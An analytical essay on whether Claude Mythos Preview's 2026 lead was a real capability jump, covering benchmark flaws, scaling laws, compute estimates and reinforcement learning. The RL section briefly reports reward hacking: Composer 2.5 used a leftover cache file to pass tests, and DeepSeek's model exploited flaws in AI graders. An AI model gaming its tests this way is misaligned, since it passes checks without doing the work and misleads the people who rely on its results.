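Nguyen and Fithian also found that the same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different gains in capability. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent leaps made by older models with horizons of a few minutes were therefore smaller than they looked. This doesn't affect the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, whose horizons are far above that range. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the longer tasks METR adds could include another range where difficulty barely changes with length, or one where it rises unusually fast.

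### Release dates

Trend lines date each model by its release, but the delay between finishing a model and releasing it varies. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 14 points a year, and the company normally releases each model four months after finishing it. If it releases one model after only a month, that model will appear three months, or 3.5 points, ahead of trend. The next model, released on the usual schedule, will be back on the trend line. A long gap between releases doesn't have this effect, because the definition of a jump already allows for the time elapsed.

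The essay *How good is Mythos?*, published about a month after the announcement, argues that the way models are dated made Mythos Preview's lead look larger. The essay dates other models from general availability, but it dates Mythos Preview from its system card because Anthropic had not made the model generally available. Each month between the system card and a general release would take a month off the apparent lead. If Mythos Preview had gone on sale in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, its five-month lead on Anthropic's index would have been about three months. OpenAI had earlier presented outstanding results for its o3 model months before releasing it.

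How much of the lead this explains depends on how long Anthropic had earlier models internally before announcing them. Its staff had an early version of Mythos Preview 42 days before the announcement. METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic introduced that model. The interval for Mythos Preview was therefore not unusually short compared with that of a later model, but a fair test needs the same dates for Opus 4.6 and its predecessors.

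### Too few hard tests

Because the best models pass most tests, estimates of their ability depend on the few hard tasks that remain. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) then enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least 8 hours, up from 14. The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

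Having few tasks can also bias the estimate upward. METR has only rough estimates of how long each task takes people, and errors in them tend to inflate the 50% horizon for models near the top of the range. METR (2026) suggests that a correction might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. If horizons double every four months, a 30% reduction removes about two months of progress. But Opus 4.6 was also near the top of the range, so the correction would lower both models' horizons and change the gap between them by less than that.

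Faulty tests can hide progress for a while and then exaggerate it. SWE-bench Verified scores had barely risen for almost a year when OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some graders required a function name that the problem never mentioned. *How good is Mythos?* points out that at least 16.4% of the benchmark is therefore faulty, and that a model that fails all the faulty problems can score no more than 83.6%. To score 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have solved more than half of the problems that OpenAI found faulty. Because scores had been flat for so long, this result came ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend.

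The essay suggests that the model memorised answers, which Anthropic had examined and rejected as the main explanation. A very able model might guess some of the missing requirements, so the score doesn't prove memorisation. But Anthropic's median estimate of the probability of memorisation is higher for SWE-bench Pro (42%) than for SWE-bench Verified (35%), although Pro's designers chose its problems to make memorisation less likely. Either Mythos Preview had seen more of Pro than anyone intended or the estimates are unreliable, and both possibilities weaken Anthropic's reassurance.

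Developers may also tune models to their own tests without cheating. A company that checks every experimental version against the same private benchmarks will keep the changes that raise those scores, including some that don't improve the model at anything else. Outsiders can't check for this directly, but they can see whether the jump also appears on tests the company doesn't control.

### Outside measurements

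The table gives estimates of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of trend. The first row comes from Anthropic and the last from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The time-horizon row is converted from METR's figures, assuming that Opus 4.6 was on trend and that horizons double every four months. The other rows come from *How good is Mythos?*.

| Measure | Months ahead of trend | Range |
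|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, against its own earlier models | 5 | – |
| Public ECI, reconstructed | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| Public ECI with SWE-bench Pro and other changes | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 3 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 1.2 | – |
| Time horizon (early version) | 0 or more | −4 to 7 |
| Cybersecurity tests, pooled in May | 0.75 | up to 2.6 |
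| Cybersecurity index, June | 7 | 3 to 13 |

On general ability, the lead shrinks from five months to one or two. Most of the difference seems to come from the trend line rather than from Anthropic's use of private tests. Anthropic drew its line through its own models, whereas *How good is Mythos?* compares Mythos Preview with the best models from all companies. The essay also converts Anthropic's score for Mythos Preview to the public scale, which gives about 161 points and a lead of 1.6 months. That conversion keeps the results of the private tests and changes only the units, so the lead would still be five months if it were measured against Anthropic's line.

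By the essay's figures, the line through all companies' models was near 157 when Opus 4.6 came out with a score of 155.2. Anthropic was then about six weeks behind the frontier, and two months later it was about seven weeks ahead. That change was large for Anthropic but modest for the field. Other companies' models soon matched part of this gain. Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 82.0% for Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 Pro had beaten Mythos Preview on BrowseComp by 90.1% to 86.9%. Much of the remaining lead comes from coding. Without SWE-bench Pro, the essay's higher estimate falls by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress.

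Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale, also looks close to trend on the public index. It scored 162.5, 12.5 points more than GPT-5 scored ten months earlier. That is a pace of 15 points a year, compared with the frontier's usual 14. Given the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone, the pace could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year.

The time-horizon estimates are consistent with either a jump or steady progress. METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, against about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. A rise from 12 to 16 hours is less than two months of progress at the recent rate, and the models were two months apart. At 55 hours, Mythos Preview would be about seven months ahead of that trend. The 16-hour figure is a lower limit because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The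 reconstructed ECI scores point to a little more than one doubling, or 25 to 29 hours, which is inside the interval. On the day of the announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted 16 hours from general benchmark scores, which is also consistent with METR's result.

The result does make an enormous leap unlikely. The Decoder reported that METR thought its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the publicly known ones, even if they couldn't measure the difference precisely. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, but judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, partly because of additional evidence from Anthropic.

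*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that progress on some abilities is still exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months and says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Progress was much less impressive on tasks whose answers a program can't check. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A jump on coding tests may therefore overstate the gain in research ability, which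 depends heavily on judgment.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case in which better measurement increased the estimated jump. In May, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available tests and found Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead and GPT-5.5 three months ahead. Epoch gives two reasons why earlier comparisons showed a tie. Some used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were hard enough to separate them. METR's time horizon estimate also comes from an early version, so it may understate the capability of the model Anthropic announced.

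Most of Epoch's benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that turns a known software flaw into a working attack. The jump still appears in this skill, since even the low end of the 90% interval is three months ahead of trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated network called Cooling Tower. No model had completed the attack from start to finish until the April version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts, and every other model still failed all ten.

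The evidence on finding unknown flaws is weaker, although the raw numbers are more striking. Among 21 organisations that Epoch tracked, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they were also searching much harder than before. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already searched it with several other AI tools.

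## The view that larger pretraining runs cause the jumps

Mythos Preview's lead in general ability looks smaller when measured better, but part of it remains, especially in cybersecurity and over Anthropic's own earlier models. The simplest explanation would be that Anthropic trained a bigger model, which requires no breakthrough by a person or an AI. Researchers have known since about 2020 that larger pretraining runs produce better models, and they can predict part of the improvement before a run starts.

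### Scaling laws

During pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 100% chance would have a loss of 0.

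In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a short formula predicts the loss well:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

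Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The formula gives it penalties of 0.083 for size and 0.163 for data, which bring its predicted loss to 1.937. With ten times the compute, a laboratory could make both the model and the dataset 3.2 times larger. The penalties would then fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss would fall to 1.865. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%.

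The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072, and the next lowers it by only 0.051. The reduction also depends on how the laboratory spends the compute. If it put the first tenfold increase entirely into a bigger model and collected no more text, the loss would fall by about 0.045.

These forecasts also work on new models. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a team that published a predicted loss of 2.252 before starting a training run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The finished model's loss was slightly lower.

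### From loss to ability

It is much harder to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Loss is an average over all text, most of which has nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose 1% of tokens are the difficult steps in proofs and programs, and a larger model has a loss of 1 on those tokens where a smaller one had 3. The larger model typically gives the correct step a probability of 37% instead of 5%, which could turn a useless assistant into a good one. Yet this improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.02, less than a third of the fall in the Chinchilla example.

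OpenAI's measurements show that loss is a poor guide to when new abilities will appear. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Years ago, a researcher could have extended the trend line to 0.76 without knowing that models would start to prove new theorems there. OpenAI's test set differs from Hoffmann's, so the two sets of losses are not comparable.

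Extra scale can also bring shrinking returns on a single type of task. An older estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%, while a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%. The slowdown remains after the S-curve correction, with the first tenfold increase adding 0.48 units of ability and the second 0.29. Scale can therefore cause a jump only if a company increases it by a large factor at once, or if the new model passes some threshold, such as being reliable enough for long tasks.

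### Why size would increase in steps

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. But a pretraining run takes months and a great deal of money, so a company usually gets several releases out of one pretrained model by training it further, rather than making its flagship slightly bigger each time. A bigger model also costs more to run per token, and there is little point in offering one until there are enough chips to serve it and enough customers willing to pay.

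Companies therefore sell models in size classes, or tiers. Anthropic introduced three, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in March 2024. If a company keeps the same top tier for 18 months while the compute available for training grows fivefold a year, its next tier can use 11 times as much. On the rough conversion from Meta's Llama models, that increase corresponds to nearly 10 points on the public index, or about eight months of progress. The whole gain arrives on the day the new tier is released, even though the available compute grew steadily.

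Laboratories may have postponed more growth in training compute than this example suggests. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have allowed 56 times. The fivefold trend describes the biggest training runs, which often did not produce the best models. Laboratories had found ways to improve models with less compute, mainly in RL, and had little reason to make them larger. Once those gains began to run out, laboratories could make up years of postponed growth in one or two runs.

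### Was Mythos Preview a larger model?

Mythos Preview is probably larger than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic has not published its size or training compute. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier, called Capybara, above Opus. Its price is also consistent with a larger model. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. A model with five times the parameters might well cost five times as much to run, but Anthropic could also have charged more because the model was scarce and in demand.

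The best-known estimate of Mythos Preview's compute comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes. He expected that "scaling up and/or improving pretraining" had substantially driven the new generation of models, and speculated that Mythos Preview took around 10<sup>27</sup> operations. He based that number on Anthropic's total number of chips, which is weak evidence of the size of any one run.

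Better methods require facts that Anthropic does not disclose. As Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, analysts can calculate the number of operations from the model's design, for example with 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, or estimate it from the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, performs about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would need more than 300,000 such chips for the same period.

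The table sets Greenblatt's number beside other figures for recent models.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 10<sup>27</sup> | Speculation from Anthropic's total supply of chips |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Epoch AI's estimate, the highest in its database |
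| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10<sup>26</sup> | Statement by an Anthropic co-founder |

At fivefold growth a year, Grok 4's figure would have reached about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> by April 2026, so a run of 10<sup>27</sup> would have been ordinary by the industry's long-term trend. It would still have been exceptional in practice. Our World in Data, which published the GPT-6 Astra figure in December, lists no larger run. However, about half of the notable models in Epoch's database, including many of the newest, have no figure.

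The last row of the table is the newest evidence and the only evidence from inside the company. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote in December that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, many of them far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the operation counts include RL.

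It is unclear whether the statement covers Mythos Preview. McCandlish said it applied to some models that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", as Mythos Preview did. But Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs, replied to backslashN that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for the Opus 4 models and now thinks that was several times too high. He considers 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible for Fable 5, a model of the new tier.

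The gain from scale depends on the ratio of the new model's training compute to the old one's, which may stay the same even if both estimates are lowered. If Opus 4.6 took 10<sup>26</sup> operations and Mythos Preview took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the Llama conversion gives a gain of about 4 points, roughly half of the 8 or so points between the two models on Anthropic's index. If Greenblatt was right that Mythos Preview took 10<sup>27</sup>, scale could account for the whole gain. If it took less than 10<sup>26</sup>, scale might explain very little. The conversion is rough, so these figures can only show whether the contribution of scale was small or large.

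Claude Opus 4.7's return to the old trend is weak evidence for the size explanation. If Anthropic had found a method that improves models of every size, one might expect Opus 4.7 to benefit too, whereas a gain from size would appear only in the bigger model. But Anthropic may have pretrained Opus 4.7 before the method was ready.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and many people saw it as proof that scaling had stopped working. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than the smaller, older Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

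GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the scaling trend predicted. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta had released the models within eight months of each other, so its methods had little time to change. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the resulting trend line.

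Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show why such a gain could still disappoint. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's index, and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary, gives the numbers for four OpenAI models. OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 with a great deal of RL.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
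|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model, so better pretraining raised the score substantially. But o1, released before GPT-4.5, had scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 looked poor because a method other than pretraining had raised the standard faster. Scores also rose across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, from 130 to 133 and then 140, although their pretraining losses were almost equal.

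GPT-5 is harder to explain by size. Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and according to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations to continue the pattern. OpenAI very likely used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, yet it still became the best model of its day. According to Epoch AI, this was possible because the new kind of RL let a company reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. OpenAI could in principle have applied that RL to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but competitors were already ahead of it at coding, and it didn't have time for the extra experiments and practice data this would have required.

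A company can therefore make a much better flagship without a larger pretraining run, and a larger run does not guarantee the best model. This leaves a more limited claim, that a large model makes a jump once a company also gives it the RL it had worked out on smaller ones. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without that RL. Mythos Preview probably had it, which makes it a better test of the combination than of size alone. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that the model's gains in cyberattack came mostly from RL aimed directly at that skill.

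Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, is often cited on the other side. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, credited its gains to better pretraining and post-training, and said the pretraining improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. This is good evidence that pretraining could still produce a big gain in late 2025, but Google did not say that the pretraining run was larger.

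Pretraining can improve through better data and methods as well as through larger runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of the published methods and the public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and the newer model designs and training recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, ten million times fewer than a flagship run of 10<sup>26</sup>, so the exact factors may not apply at that scale. But a company that improves its data this much could get a jump from pretraining with a run no larger than its last.

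### The loss curves of 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on part of its own code, which it had kept out of training. This is the best public evidence on the subject, because nobody outside the company had been able to track pretraining separately from later changes to a model.

Pretraining improved very little for years before losses began to fall quickly in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one change in slope to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that,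 7.1 times as fast.

Size alone can hardly have produced this long pause in pretraining followed by a burst, although the pattern seems to fit the size-tier argument. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, had a loss only about 0.034 lower. OpenAI's newest models have losses below 0.8, at least 0.076 lower than GPT-4.5's. At that rate, achieving this reduction through compute alone would take more than a hundred times GPT-4.5's pretraining compute, and no known run comes near that. Most of the improvement must have come from better data and methods, unless the measurements are wrong. That is possible, since OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

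In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commentator on the forum LessWrong, offers a plausible account of how this happened. gw recalls that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the postponed growth included methods as well as size, because OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary discoveries by human researchers at once, and then used its accumulated spare compute in several larger runs.

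The burst in pretraining did not produce an equal burst in ability. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with weaker pretraining could then make up much of the difference by reasoning for longer. GPT-5.5 fits this explanation, since it matched Mythos Preview on several tests even though its loss, by Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, was similar to GPT-4.5's.

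Anthropic's curve, however, includes an unreleased model from November that had both a much lower pretraining loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. It is the newest of three unreleased models in Kaplan's figures. Anthropic has not said whether it used more compute on that model or trained it better.

### What the view predicts

If size causes the jumps, a company's scores should jump when it introduces a larger tier of model, then rise at the old rate until the next tier. Its smaller models should stay near the earlier trend, except where the company trains them on the large model's output. Rivals' scores should also jump when they introduce larger models, and the gain of the first two months should not recur every two months.

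Anthropic's later models do not fit the second half of this well. METR found that growth in training compute does not explain the company's faster pace, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits the company's scores well only by combining a step at Mythos Preview with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The next tier will be a cleaner test. Nesov expects it to come from a pretraining run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027, and guesses it will take about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, five times his figure for Fable 5. On the Llama conversion, that increase alone would add 6 to 7 points.

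## The view that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning cause them

A larger jump than Mythos Preview's came in 2024, and pretraining contributed almost nothing to it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro set a record of 132.3 on the public ECI in May 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December, according to Epoch AI's data, although its pretraining loss was no lower than GPT-4o's. The record had been rising by roughly 5 to 8 points a year, depending on how the trend is fitted, so o1 was about 8 to 17 months ahead of that trend. OpenAI had changed the second stage of training, using RL to teach the model to reason at length before answering. On this view, later flagships also jump because their developers give them much more RL, or better practice tasks, than their predecessors had.

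### Learning from checked answers

The most detailed public account of this kind of training is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from a Chinese company whose reasoning model scored close to o1. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and had it write 16 separate answers to each question. A program then scored them. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the code against a set of test cases. The training procedure compared each score *r<sub>i</sub>* with the others in its group:

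$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The procedure then adjusts the model to make the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, and the score of an experimental version called R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

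If the 16 answers are all right or all wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Practice tasks therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time. A company that wants to keep improving a model needs a steady supply of harder tasks.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains how the company, which makes a coding tool, produces such tasks from ordinary software. An AI agent takes a working program with many automatic tests and deletes one feature, leaving the rest intact. The model in training has to write the feature again, and its reward depends on whether the feature's tests pass, so nobody has to invent the problem or mark the answer. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous version, and it selected and created harder ones during the run as the model began to solve most of the old ones.

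The method has two weaknesses that get worse as tasks get longer. First, an attempt at a large coding task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in a single score, so it is hard to tell which decisions helped. Cursor partly addresses this by inserting a hint where the model went wrong and training the model to act as it would have with the hint. Second, a model can learn to pass the tests without doing the work. Composer 2.5 once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the code that the agent had deleted.

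### Why the gains are uneven

A program can check a proof's final number or run a piece of code in seconds, but it can't judge the quality of an essay. DeepSeek used other AI models to score general answers, but found that its model learned to exploit flaws in their scoring if this training went on too long. It therefore used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. R1-Zero, which was trained only on checkable questions, was poor at writing.

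The same pattern appears across companies. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares reasoning models with their likely non-reasoning counterparts, and finds large gains in mathematics but hardly any in creative fiction or in guessing where a photograph was taken. Still, only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement, and scores on most rose by more than 5 percentage points. Some of what a model learns from checkable tasks evidently carries over to other tasks, although most benchmarks also consist of questions with checkable answers.

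RL also changes how much a model writes, and it taught DeepSeek's R1-Zero to use extra inference compute. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, though DeepSeek did not reward length. Answers in which the model checked its work and tried another approach were more often right, so RL made them more common. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in training, answer length and scores both jumped.

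### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

If RL and longer reasoning changed the pace of progress, the change should appear in the long-run record. Epoch AI looked for it in April 2026 using four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs. For each metric, Epoch fitted eight curves of score (*y*) against time in years (*t*).

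| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A one-time step and a new rate |
| Kinked line | A line that may change slope once | A new rate without a step |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct<sup>2</sup> | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
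| Power law | y = a + b(t + t<sub>0</sub>)<sup>p</sup>, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be<sup>ct</sup> | A rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t<sub>0</sub> − t) | Progress that becomes infinite on a fixed date |

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured its error in predicting scores over the next six months. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated this to the end of the record. The other metrics had different starting dates. Epoch also tried shorter and longer forecasts, and prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. To test how robust the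 ranking was, it removed single models or short stretches of data and checked whether a different curve then ranked first.

On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models, which is both a level shift and a slope change. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line forecast best, and there was no sign of acceleration.

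WeirdML is an exception because a program can check its answers too, yet its trend shows no clear break. Epoch suggests this is because a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their RL on that kind of work. If so, the gains appear mainly on the kinds of tasks companies train on, rather than on every task a program can check. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a break in its trend could easily go unnoticed.

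Epoch also cautions that several of the accelerating curves forecast individual metrics nearly as well as the reasoning split did, so the precise rate of growth can't be determined from the study. It notes that the three metrics that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted, and that its check on the ranking is an approximation, not a formal statistical test. Another possible objection is that Epoch chose the split knowing that reasoning models had done well, which gave that curve an advantage even though the later scores were hidden in the test.

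The timing fits this view only roughly. In an earlier analysis with kinked lines, Epoch AI found that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model. But the ECI's break came in April, five months before that release. The true break may be later than the fitted one, because a kinked line can't jump upward and may have to steepen early to fit a sudden rise.

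### Ord's case that longer reasoning does most of the work

RL might raise scores by making a model better at each step of its reasoning, or by letting it take many more steps. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most of the gain comes from the extra steps. He first compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He estimated what the new model would score if it wrote only as much as the old one, then added the gain from letting it write up to about 30 times more. The gains below are in percentage points.

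| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share due to longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI had split the same improvement about evenly between training and longer thinking. It attributed to training all of the improvement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed with extended thinking turned off. But even in that mode, the new model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the old one, so Ord's comparison at equal length is fairer. That comparison relies on the two models having had much the same pretraining. Anthropic's later figures support this, since the models' pretraining losses were almost equal.

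Ord then compared the gains from adding RL compute with those from adding inference compute. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 shows that 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. After the S-curve correction, those gains are 2.8 and 1.4 units of ability, so RL's gain was half as large. At that rate, RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute, or tenfold to match about a threefold increase. Ord's essay *How well does RL scale?* (2025) connects this to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn from, whereas a long attempt at a checkable task may yield only a pass or a fail.

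The percentages in the table depend on the order of the calculation. Ord adds the better training first, then the longer reasoning. If Ord had first given the old model 30 times as many tokens, it would probably have gained little, because nobody had trained it to use them, and the calculation would then have attributed most of the improvement to RL. The two work together, like length and width in the area of a rectangle. Ord accepts that RL makes the longer reasoning useful, and mainly argues that users must keep paying for that reasoning. A commenter on the essay objected that RL lets a model solve problems that an older model could not solve with any amount of inference compute.

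Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's analysis but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its chart, which has only a few data points. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently in 2024, when RL was a small part of the cost, and better methods since then could have made the returns to RL compute much steeper.

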